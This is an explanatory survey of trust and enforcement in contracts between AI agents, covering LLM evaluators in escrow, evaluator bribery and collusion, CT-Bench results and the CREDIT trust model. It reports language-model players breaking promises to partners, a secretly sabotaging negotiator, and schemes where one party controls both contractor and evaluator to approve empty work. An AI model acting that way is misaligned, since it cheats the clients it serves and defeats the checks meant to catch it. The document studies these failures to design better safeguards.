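### Evaluators that judge badly

No program can check an essay or a piece of research the way it can check a hash, so a language model often evaluates such work. Sun and colleagues gave 14 models 120 answers to users' requests. People had already rated the answers for helpfulness from 0 to 4, and the researchers treated the 48 rated 3 or 4 as good and the other 72 as poor.

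The incentive condition shows what such errors would do to the labelling contract. Suppose the evaluator makes mistakes at the same rates with labels, and the contractor receives 100 for an approval and nothing otherwise. Careful work costs 60 and careless work 30, so the contractor's average gains would be:

| Evaluator | Good work approved | Poor work approved | Gain from careful work | Gain from careless work |
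|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 2B | 92% | 79% | 32 | 49 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 65% | 39% | 5 | 9 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 60% | 26% | 0 | −4 |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 48% | 22% | −12 | −8 |

With the two smallest models as evaluators, a contractor earns more by being careless than by being careful. With the 9B model, being careful is the better choice, but the contractor only breaks even. With Qwen3.6 Plus, an honest contractor should turn the job down. The stricter models approve less poor work, but they reject so much good work that the escrow is no longer worth using. The comparison is rough, because people disagree about whether an answer deserves a 2 or a 3, and a contract would normally give the evaluator clearer criteria. The first three models in the table are also small.

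A model can also fail to produce a verdict. GLM-5.3 gave no usable decision on 39 of the 120 answers, nearly always because it hit its output limit before finishing. The escrow would have refunded the client in each of these cases, whatever the quality of the work.

Adding evaluators helps only if they make different mistakes. Sun and colleagues found that Qwen3.5 9B approved 19 poor answers. When they also required approval from a second model, Gemma 4 E4B, the number fell to 17, but only because Gemma gave no usable vote on the other two. When they added a third model and let the majority decide, the number rose to 34.

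If $n$ evaluators have error rates that are equal and a correlation of $\rho$ between any two evaluators' errors, their average is only as steady as that of

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent evaluators. With a correlation of 0.5, five evaluators are worth 1.7 independent ones, and no number of them is worth more than two. A client that hires five copies of similar models is paying for very little extra protection.

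An evaluator's mistakes matter more when nobody can correct them. In the forum discussion, a developer compared ERC-8183 with Alkahest, an existing escrow system in which a contractor can revise and resubmit rejected work until the deadline. A member of the ERC-8183 team replied that the contractor can get feedback and revise before submitting, and that submitting means committing to its best work. That is reasonable when the contractor is at fault, but when an evaluator wrongly rejects good labels, the contractor has nothing to revise and still loses the payment.

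### Evaluators that cheat

An evaluator can also approve bad work on purpose. A separate survey of security in agent commerce, also called *SoK* (2026), lists three ways this can happen: an evaluator may take a bribe, one party may control both the evaluator and the contractor, or an attacker may create many evaluator identities to improve its chance of being selected.

Shared control is especially hard to detect because a program can check that two addresses differ, but not that different people own them. In the discussion of *ERC-8183*, a participant called agenttech explained that a contractor and an evaluator may be one person using two addresses. The contractor submits an empty file, the evaluator approves it, and the client loses 100, yet the ledger shows a normal completed job. Sun and colleagues note more generally that good and bad work can leave identical records if the record contains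 only a reference and an approval.

The example code pays the evaluator's fee only on approval, which gives even an honest evaluator a reason to approve. With a 5% fee, the evaluator earns 5 for approving the labels and nothing for rejecting them. According to a post in the *ERC-8183* thread, one group of developers has replaced the percentage in its own version with a fixed fee per evaluation. A fixed fee removes the bias only if the evaluator also receives it for a rejection.

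The usual defence against bribery is a deposit, or bond, that the evaluator loses if somebody shows that it approved bad work. Suppose an attack needs $t$ approvals and would gain $g$. Each evaluator has a bond $b$ for that job, and loses it with probability $q$ after a false approval. Sun and colleagues show that bribery doesn't pay if

$$b > \frac{g}{tq}$$

Suppose a contractor would gain 100 if an empty file were approved, and an evaluator who takes a bribe to approve it has a one-half chance of being exposed and losing its bond. A single evaluator then needs a bond above 200 to deter a bribe. If three evaluators must all approve, each needs a bond of about 67, so the total is the same. An evaluator without a bond risks only its future business, which is worth little if it can start again under a new name.

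A larger bond doesn't deter false approvals unless there is a way to expose them. Exposing them is easy for hashes, because anyone can repeat the calculation, but hard for essays, because a bribed evaluator can claim an honest difference of opinion. Punishing only false approvals also gives evaluators a reason to reject anything doubtful, and the client gains from those rejections if it already has the work.

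Another proposal in the thread is to choose each evaluator at random from a pool of agents that have put down deposits, which stops the client from appointing itself. A dishonest contractor that controls 5% of the pool has only a 5% chance of judging any given job of its own. But it loses nothing by submitting an empty file, so it can keep trying, and over 20 jobs it has a 64% chance of judging at least one.

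A deposit from the contractor would help. The thread on *ERC-8183* includes a proposal, AgentBond, in which a contractor that fails loses a bond to the client. With a bond of 6, each attempt at the fraud would have a 5% chance of gaining 100 and a 95% chance of losing 6, for an average loss of 0.7. However, an honest contractor also loses its bond whenever an evaluator wrongly rejects its work.

### Contracts that execute themselves

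If a program can both observe the conditions of a contract and move the goods, the agents don't need an evaluator. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) tests how much this helps language models. In its game, CT-Bench, two players cross a board of red and blue squares, and each step uses up a chip of the square's colour. Each player starts with two green chips for the start and goal squares, but one player's other chips are all red and the other's are all blue. A player that reaches the goal scores 20 points plus 5 for each chip it has left, and otherwise scores nothing.

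The players can promise to pay for each other's future steps. When the time comes, a player can refuse, even if its partner has already paid for it. Wyse and colleagues compared these promises alone with three kinds of contract that the players negotiated before moving:

- A list of squares on which one player pays for the other. A language model turns the negotiation into the list, both players confirm it, and a program then transfers the chips automatically. A player that has run out of the chips it owes scores zero.
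- An agreement in ordinary language. At each move, a language model reads the whole negotiation and decides whether the agreement covers the move.
- A promise to share points after reaching the goal, which a program enforces at the end.

Six models, most or all of them from 2025, were told to be selfish and played against copies of themselves on 80 boards. With promises alone, both players reached the goal in 60% of games. The enforced list of squares raised this to 79%. Sharing points made little difference, at 62%, and with the agreement in ordinary language, the rate was 57%.

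The program did not make the players more trustworthy. They broke the promises that remained outside the contract about as often as before, but they made 38% fewer of them. The benefit was largest for models that had done badly without a contract. Qwen-3-30B, which failed to honour 94% of its promises, went from 26% of games with both players at the goal to 68%. Both Llama models stayed about the same. (These failures include players that had run out of chips, so not all of them were defections.)

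Enforcement also helped in some games between different models. On boards where each player needed the other's chips, GPT-4.1 scored 0 on average when it moved first against Qwen-3-30B with promises alone, and 54 with the enforced list. Without enforcement, GPT-4.1 kept 6 of its 22 promises and Qwen-3-30B kept none of its 31.

The agreements in ordinary language did worst on those same boards, where both players finished in 46% of games, compared with 61% for promises alone. The players relied too much on the agreement. Each needed help with two steps, of which the agreement typically covered one or two, and players with an agreement in ordinary language made fewer extra deals to fill the gap. When they declined to trade, they cited the contract as a reason 94% of the time, compared with 74% for players with an enforced list. The judge doesn't seem to have caused the poor results, since it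 made 3 errors in the 1,155 moves it approved, though this count excludes any moves it wrongly refused.

Enforcement also can't turn a poor bargain into a good one. On boards where only one player needed help, the enforced list raised the weaker player's score by 68% but did not significantly raise the stronger player's. Only 6% of these games ended with both players doing better than they could have alone.

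### Which terms a program can enforce

Everything that matters in CT-Bench is visible to the program, including the squares, the chips and the moves. In the labelling contract, only some terms are like that:

| Term | What a program can do | What it can't settle |
|---|---|---|
| Price of 100 | Hold the money and release it | Whether the contractor has earned it |
| Delivery in three days | Compare the submission time with the deadline | Whether the submitted reference leads to real labels |
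| Four batches | Count the labels in files it can read | Whether some are guesses |
| 95% accuracy | Score the labels against images with known answers | Whether those answers are right |
| Deleting the images | Release a deposit on a set date | Whether the contractor kept a copy |

A program applies a term exactly as written, including the parts nobody cares about. In another of Sun and colleagues' tests, language models computed document hashes correctly in all 64 attempts, but only 55 of the final answers had the required format. The escrow would not have paid for the other nine. A rule that extracted the hash from the surrounding text recovered all nine, but somebody had to foresee the problem and write the rule.

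To check the accuracy term, the client could hide 100 test images with known answers among the rest and have the program pay if at least 95 of the labels match. A contractor whose labels are exactly 95% accurate will fail this test by chance about 38% of the time. Lowering the pass mark to 90 reduces that to about 1%, but a contractor with 90% accuracy will then usually pass. The client can also cheat by including wrong answers in the test. To prevent this, the two sides need an independent party to prepare the answers, so they still need an evaluator, but at an earlier stage.

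Neither the program nor the evaluator can verify that the contractor deleted the files. The contractor can produce a log that shows the deletion, but no inspection can rule out another copy. For that term of the contract, the client has to rely on what it knows about the contractor.

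## How one outcome changes the next contract

The labelling contractor delivered 90% accuracy instead of 95% and took four days instead of three. Suppose it now bids for the client's next set of images. The client can offer the same terms, ask for better ones or hire somebody else. To help the client decide, Ramchurn and colleagues provide a procedure that turns its records of past contracts into a trust score between 0 and 1 for each issue. Ramchurn's doctoral thesis, *Multi-Agent Negotiation Using Trust and Persuasion* (2005), calls the model CREDIT, corrects some of the formulas and tests the model in simulations.

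### From past outcomes to an expected shortfall

The client begins by selecting the past contracts that resemble the new one. For each issue, a function $Sim_x$ gives 1 for identical values and less for values that are further apart. The similarity of two contracts is the weighted sum

$$Sim(O, O') = \sum_x w_x \, Sim_x(v_x, v'_x)$$

To predict accuracy, the client keeps only the contracts whose overall similarity is above one threshold and whose promised accuracy is similar enough to pass another. It then takes the utility deviation on accuracy in each of them (the utility of what it got minus the utility of what was agreed) and calculates a 95% confidence interval for the average:

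$$[\delta_1, \delta_2] = \overline{\Delta U_x} \pm 1.96 \, \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{N}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of contracts it kept and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation. With 16 contracts, an average deviation of −0.12 and a standard deviation of 0.08, the range runs from −0.16 to −0.08. Ramchurn and colleagues use the term "confidence" for this kind of evidence, which comes from the client's own dealings. A narrow range means high confidence, which can be confidence that the contractor will do badly.

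The range describes the contractor's average job, and single jobs can be much worse. If a contractor does half its jobs perfectly and falls short by 0.4 on the rest, the range after 100 jobs is about −0.24 to −0.16, and none of those jobs falls inside it. A client that could be ruined by a single bad job should look at the spread of individual outcomes instead.

### Adding other clients' experience

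Other clients' opinions of the contractor make up its reputation. Clients may have different standards, so in this model they exchange ratings under three labels, "Bad", "Average" and "Good". For each label $L$, a function $\mu_L$ states from 0 to 1 how well the label fits a given deviation $u$. In a simple version, "Average" fits to the degree $1 - |u|$, "Bad" fits a shortfall to the degree of its size, and "Good" does the same for a surplus. The client's confidence in a label is the lower of its fits at the two ends of the range:

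$$C(x, L) = \min(\mu_L(\delta_1), \mu_L(\delta_2))$$

For the range from −0.16 to −0.08, this gives 0.84 for "Average", 0.08 for "Bad" and 0 for "Good". Suppose other clients have had better results, and their ratings come to 0.96, 0.02 and 0. The client combines the two sources:

$$CR(x, L) = \kappa \, C(x, L) + (1 - \kappa) \, Rep(x, L), \qquad \kappa = \min(1, n/n_{min})$$

$n$ is the number of past contracts with this contractor, and $n_{min}$ is the number after which the client relies on its own experience alone. If $n$ is 16 and $n_{min}$ is 32, the two sources count equally and the combined ratings are 0.90, 0.05 and 0. The client converts these back into deviations. "Average" fits deviations between −0.10 and 0.10 to a degree of at least 0.90, and "Bad" fits deviations of −0.05 or lower to a degree of at least 0.05, so the client expects a deviation between −0.10 and −0.05.

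The formula for $\kappa$ has "max" in the 2004 paper and "min" in the thesis. The "max" must be a mistake, because the weight on the client's own experience would then never be below 1, and a client with no experience would ignore reputation just when it needed it. After 64 contracts the weight on reputation would be −1, so praise from other clients would count against the contractor.

A smaller problem is that $n$ in the 2004 paper includes the contracts that the similarity test removed. A long run of tiny jobs could therefore make a client ignore other clients' reports about large ones. Counting only the contracts that passed the test would be better.

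### The trust score

Trust in the contractor on an issue depends on the worst deviation in the combined range:

$$T(x) = \min(1,\; 1 + \delta_{worst})$$

In the example, this is 1 − 0.10 = 0.90. A contractor scores 1 if the client expects it to keep or exceed its promise.

Here too the 2004 formula doesn't fit its own definitions. It subtracts the highest value in the range from 1, although shortfalls are defined as negative. The labelling contractor would get full trust if it always fell short, and less if it delivered more than it promised. The formula works if losses are positive numbers, as in the thesis's pseudocode. The thesis's main text keeps shortfalls negative and uses the version above.

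Overall trust is a weighted average of trust on each issue. Suppose trust is 0.90 on accuracy and 0.80 on delivery, and an escrow fixes the price so that the contractor can't change it. The client leaves price out and rescales the weights for accuracy and delivery from 0.5 and 0.3 to 0.625 and 0.375, which gives an overall trust of 0.86. The client can compare this score with those of other bidders.

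### What trust changes in the negotiation

A client that expects a shortfall can ask for more than it needs. Suppose it won't accept accuracy below 90%, which has a utility of 0.6. Since it expects to lose up to 0.10, it should refuse any promise with a utility below 0.7. If utility rises evenly from 0.6 at 90% to 0.9 at 95%, the lowest promise it should accept is about 91.7%. In general, it accepts a promised value $v$ only if every value it then expects to receive is acceptable:

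$$EV(x, v) \subseteq [v_{min}, v_{max}]$$

The contractor could respond by promising more without delivering more, but the client would then record a larger shortfall. If the expected shortfall is large enough, no promise will satisfy the client and the negotiation fails.

Ramchurn also considers a client that makes up for its expected loss by breaking its side of the contract. If the contractor keeps records too, it will trust the client less and may break its side in return, until they stop dealing with each other. A tougher demand during negotiation is safer, because the contractor can refuse it before anyone has lost anything.

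Low trust also makes contracts longer. Suppose the client assumes that any contractor charging 100 for labels with 95% accuracy will also delete the images afterwards. If it doubts that the accuracy will be 95%, it has less reason to count on the deletion. Ramchurn and colleagues therefore have the client check how much it trusts the contractor on the issues from which it inferred the unwritten term. The client adds the term to the negotiation if that trust is at or below a threshold, and otherwise leaves it out to save time.

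This check doesn't catch honest misunderstandings. A contractor with a perfect record on accuracy may not know that the client expects deletion, and the client's high trust would then keep the subject from coming up. Checking the contractor's record on deletion itself, or asking the contractor, would make more sense.

Ramchurn tested both effects in a simulated market where internet providers sell connections to users. The contract covers price, bandwidth, payment date and security, and each side can break the terms it controls. When both sides trusted each other enough to leave one further issue each out of the negotiation, they needed 3.08 offers on average to reach a deal, compared with 3.47 when they negotiated everything. The user's utility hardly changed, but those two issues mattered little to the user, and the simulation gave them values that suited both sides, so a misunderstanding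 could not cause harm.

Tougher demands eventually shut out cheats, but slowly. In one test, an honest provider faced a user that broke every term it controlled as badly as it could. The user started with an excellent reputation, and half of the values acceptable to either side were acceptable to both. They signed 39 contracts before the provider's demands became too high for a deal. When the overlap was 90%, they signed 494.

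CREDIT did better with milder cheats, such as a user that paid up to four days late. The provider lost money on some early contracts while it still trusted the user's reputation, then adjusted its demands and made acceptable deals. A provider using an older model, which cuts trust by a quarter after any breach, stopped dealing with such users after 13 contracts, however mild their breaches. Ramchurn had to adapt the older model for this comparison because its designers had not used trust to set negotiation demands.

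### Earning trust in order to betray it

A contractor can also earn trust on small contracts and then exploit it on a large one. It might label thirty tiny sets of images perfectly for 2 each, then take 100 in advance for a large set and disappear. Ramchurn and colleagues give eBay as an example of this kind of fraud. The similarity test is meant to prevent it by having the client ignore the tiny contracts when it assesses the large one.

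Whether this works depends on the thresholds. Price has a weight of only 0.2 in the labelling contract, so a tiny job with the same accuracy and delivery time has a similarity of 0.8 even if the prices have nothing in common. A threshold of 0.75 would include it. To exclude it, the client needs a higher threshold or a larger weight on price when it compares contracts.

A patient contractor could also work its way up to higher-priced contracts. If the client treats prices within 20% of each other as similar, the contractor can get from 50 to 104 in four steps. The client can slow this down by requiring several good jobs at each level. Ramchurn's simulations don't show how well the similarity test works, because CREDIT leaves it out and uses the whole history.

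The model's other safeguard is that a contractor earns no trust by meeting terms that an institution fully guarantees. Those terms also carry no risk for the client in a new contract, even if the contractor is usually late. Both hold only if the penalty covers the client's whole loss. If it covers half, the client still bears some risk, and delivering on time is some evidence of good faith.

### When future business is worth more than cheating

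So far the contractor's behaviour has been something for the client to predict, but the prospect of more work can also change it. Let $g$ be what the contractor gains by breaking the current contract, and $v$ what it gains from each later contract with this client, compared with having no such contract. After each contract, there is a probability $\delta$ that another will follow. An honest contractor can then expect future gains of

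$$\delta v + \delta^2 v + \delta^3 v + \dots = \frac{\delta v}{1 - \delta}$$

If the client always notices a breach and never hires the contractor again, a breach costs the contractor all of this. It does at least as well by keeping the contract if

$$g \le \frac{\delta v}{1 - \delta}, \qquad \text{or equivalently} \qquad \delta \ge \frac{g}{g + v}$$

Sajja and Zimmermann apply this condition to ContractSim, and it is written here in terms of gains. The lost business is an exit cost, so any penalty for leaving adds to it. If $\delta$ also reflects a preference for money now over money later, it is lower than the probability alone.

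The labelling contractor gains 40 from each honest contract. If the client notices a breach only with probability $d$, the right-hand side of the first inequality shrinks to $d$ times its size, which gives the last row of this table:

| Way of cheating | One-time gain | Chance of another contract needed to deter it |
|---|---|---|
| Takes 100 in advance and does nothing | 60 | 60% |
| Takes 25 before each batch and skips the last batch | 15 | 27% |
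| Labels carelessly and is always caught | 30 | 43% |
| Labels carelessly and is caught half the time | 30 | 60% |

A forgiving client deters cheating less. Suppose it responds to careless labelling by bargaining harder, which costs the contractor 5 on each later contract instead of the whole 40. To deter carelessness, the chance of another contract then has to be at least 30/35, or 86%, even if the client always notices. The users in Ramchurn's simulations followed fixed strategies regardless of incentives, so the tests show how CREDIT adjusts to cheats but not whether it deters them. A contractor that could cheat 39 times before losing a client would have little reason to stop.

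Reputation has the opposite effect. If three clients offer the same amount of work and all leave after any one of them reports a breach, $v$ rises to 120. The minimum chance of further work that would stop the contractor from running off with the 100 then falls from 60% to 33%.

### Last contracts and new names

If both sides know that a contract is their last, $\delta$ is 0 and the prospect of future business doesn't deter defection. If they know there will be exactly ten contracts, cooperation unravels from the tenth back to the first, as it did with the batches within one contract. An uncertain end avoids this as long as the chance of another contract stays high enough.

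Ramchurn notes that CREDIT reacts slowly when a partner cheats after a long run of good behaviour, as a partner might if it knew the relationship was about to end. One bad outcome hardly moves the average of a hundred good ones. Giving recent contracts more weight would help, but no change to the client's trust can punish a contractor that isn't coming back. The client would have to protect itself within the last contract, for example by paying in smaller steps, or rely on the contractor's wish to impress other clients.

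A contractor that can cheaply take a new name can breach a contract, abandon its old reputation and return as a newcomer. The breach then costs it only the price of the name and the earnings it loses while it builds a new record. If newcomers get the same terms as everyone else, that is almost nothing. If they gain 20 instead of 40 on each of their first three contracts, starting again costs 60 (ignoring discounting), which is just enough to deter the contractor from stealing the advance payment. Honest newcomers also lose this 60.

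Newcomers fare much worse under CREDIT. If an agent has no record and no reputation, its expected deviations range from −1 to 1, so trust in it is 0. Ramchurn suggests that an agent whose only available partner has a low reputation might deal through an institution that guarantees most or all of the terms. But agents earn no trust from guaranteed terms, so a newcomer that clients hire only under full guarantees will never build a record. To find out whether the newcomer is reliable, a client has to leave some term unguaranteed, preferably one whose breach would do little harm.

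Making names harder to replace would help more. Ramchurn points out that trust models work only if agents can recognise one another, which requires some form of authentication. A certificate that ties the contractor to its principal would make the principal accountable for what its earlier agents did.

### Trust and penalties together

Urbano, in *Trust and Normative Control in Multi-Agent Systems*, compared trust with penalties in a simulation where contractors sometimes betray their clients. Eighty clients hired from 120 contractors that differed in ability and integrity. A contractor with limited stock might drop an existing contract when a better one came along, and was less likely to do so if it had high integrity, valued the relationship or faced a large penalty. A betrayed client reduced its trust in that contractor to 0. These are the results for contractors of mixed integrity:

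| What clients used | Contracts fulfilled | Contracts betrayed | Opportunities to betray that contractors took | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 70.8% | 2.8% | 21.7% | 0 |
| Penalties | 72.1% | 1.7% | 13.2% | 0.230 |
| Trust | 83.3% | 5.5% | 18.0% | 0 |
| Both | 84.6% | 4.4% | 14.3% | 0.096 |

Trust helped mainly by steering clients away from incompetent contractors. Clients that used trust alone lost 11.2% of their contracts because the contractor lacked ability, compared with 26.5% for clients that used neither. But trust nearly doubled the share of contracts that ended in betrayal. Clients kept choosing the same contractors, so those contractors held several contracts at once and had more to drop when a new offer arrived.

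Urbano treats this effect as a bias of the simulation, though it may be real in markets where good contractors are popular and short of capacity. Urbano prefers to compare the share of opportunities to betray that contractors took. By that measure, trust reduced betrayal somewhat, and penalties reduced it more. Clients that used both trust and penalties could also use much smaller penalties, because they set lower ones for contractors they trusted. When all the contractors had high integrity, adding penalties to trust made no significant difference to the share of contracts fulfilled.

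Urbano's contractors behave according to theories about betrayal in organisations, not observation. The exact percentages therefore matter less than the fact that the two methods address different problems. A penalty can't make an incompetent contractor competent, and a contractor with a good record may still accept a better offer.

### Language models that knew whom to distrust

In these simulations, a program turns trust into a choice or a demand, but a language model that receives a trust score has to work out for itself how to use it. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can do this.

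Five agents negotiated over a project with five issues, and a deal needed four of their five votes. One agent secretly wanted the talks to fail. The same agents played 20 games with different projects, and only their trust scores carried over from one game to the next. With one scoring method, the beta reputation system, each agent counted another's good and bad acts, and a program calculated the score. With $p$ good acts and $n$ bad ones, after discounting older evidence, trust is

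$$T = \frac{p + 1}{p + n + 2}$$

With the other two methods, the model scored the others itself, either by a fixed set of criteria or by its own.

The main tests used two 2025 models, Gemini-2.5-Flash and Grok-4.1-Fast. With two stubborn negotiators among the four honest agents, all three methods ranked the saboteur lowest in at least 82.5% of assessments by the fifth game. Yet the scores alone did not significantly raise the rate of agreement for either model. This table shows Grok's results with one stubborn negotiator, using the beta reputation system wherever the scores came from experience:

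| What the agents received | Games that ended in agreement |
|---|---|
| No trust scores | 45.5% |
| Trust scores | 35.5% |
| The same scores, with instructions for using them | 66.0% |
| A score of 0.5 for everyone, with the instructions | 49.0% |
| Random scores, with the instructions | 55.5% |

Sarker and colleagues define the trust-agreement gap as the highest agreement rate a model could reach with its existing trust scores, under the best possible instructions, minus the rate it does reach:

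$$\Delta_{TA} = \sup_{I} \alpha(I) - \alpha$$

Here $\alpha(I)$ is the agreement rate under instructions $I$. The table gives only a lower bound on the gap, because nobody can try every instruction. For Grok, that bound is 66.0 − 35.5 = 30.5 percentage points. With two stubborn negotiators, the same comparison gave 3.5 points, which could be chance.

Many games failed by a single vote. An honest negotiator held out for better terms and rejected a deal that all the honest agents could have accepted, and its vote and the saboteur's together blocked the deal. These negotiators had usually identified the saboteur, but they recognised in only 0.8% of cases that the saboteur's rejection made their own vote decisive. The instructions made Grok's stubborn negotiators more willing to settle with agents they trusted. Gemini often identified the saboteur more accurately than Grok but gained less, because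 it ignored or overrode its trust scores in 74% to 94% of the decisive rejections.

The problem may not affect every model. DeepSeek-V4-Flash reached agreement in 94.5% of games without trust scores, which left little room for improvement. The agents in these games never carried out a contract, so the trust scores reflected how agents negotiated, not whether they kept their word.

A labelling client that runs on a language model may identify an unreliable contractor and then sign the usual contract with it. The model would have to work out from an accuracy score of 0.90 that it should insist on 91.7%, or get the deletion of the images in writing. The client's principal could have ordinary code calculate the minimum and list the extra terms, then give the model those instead of the score.
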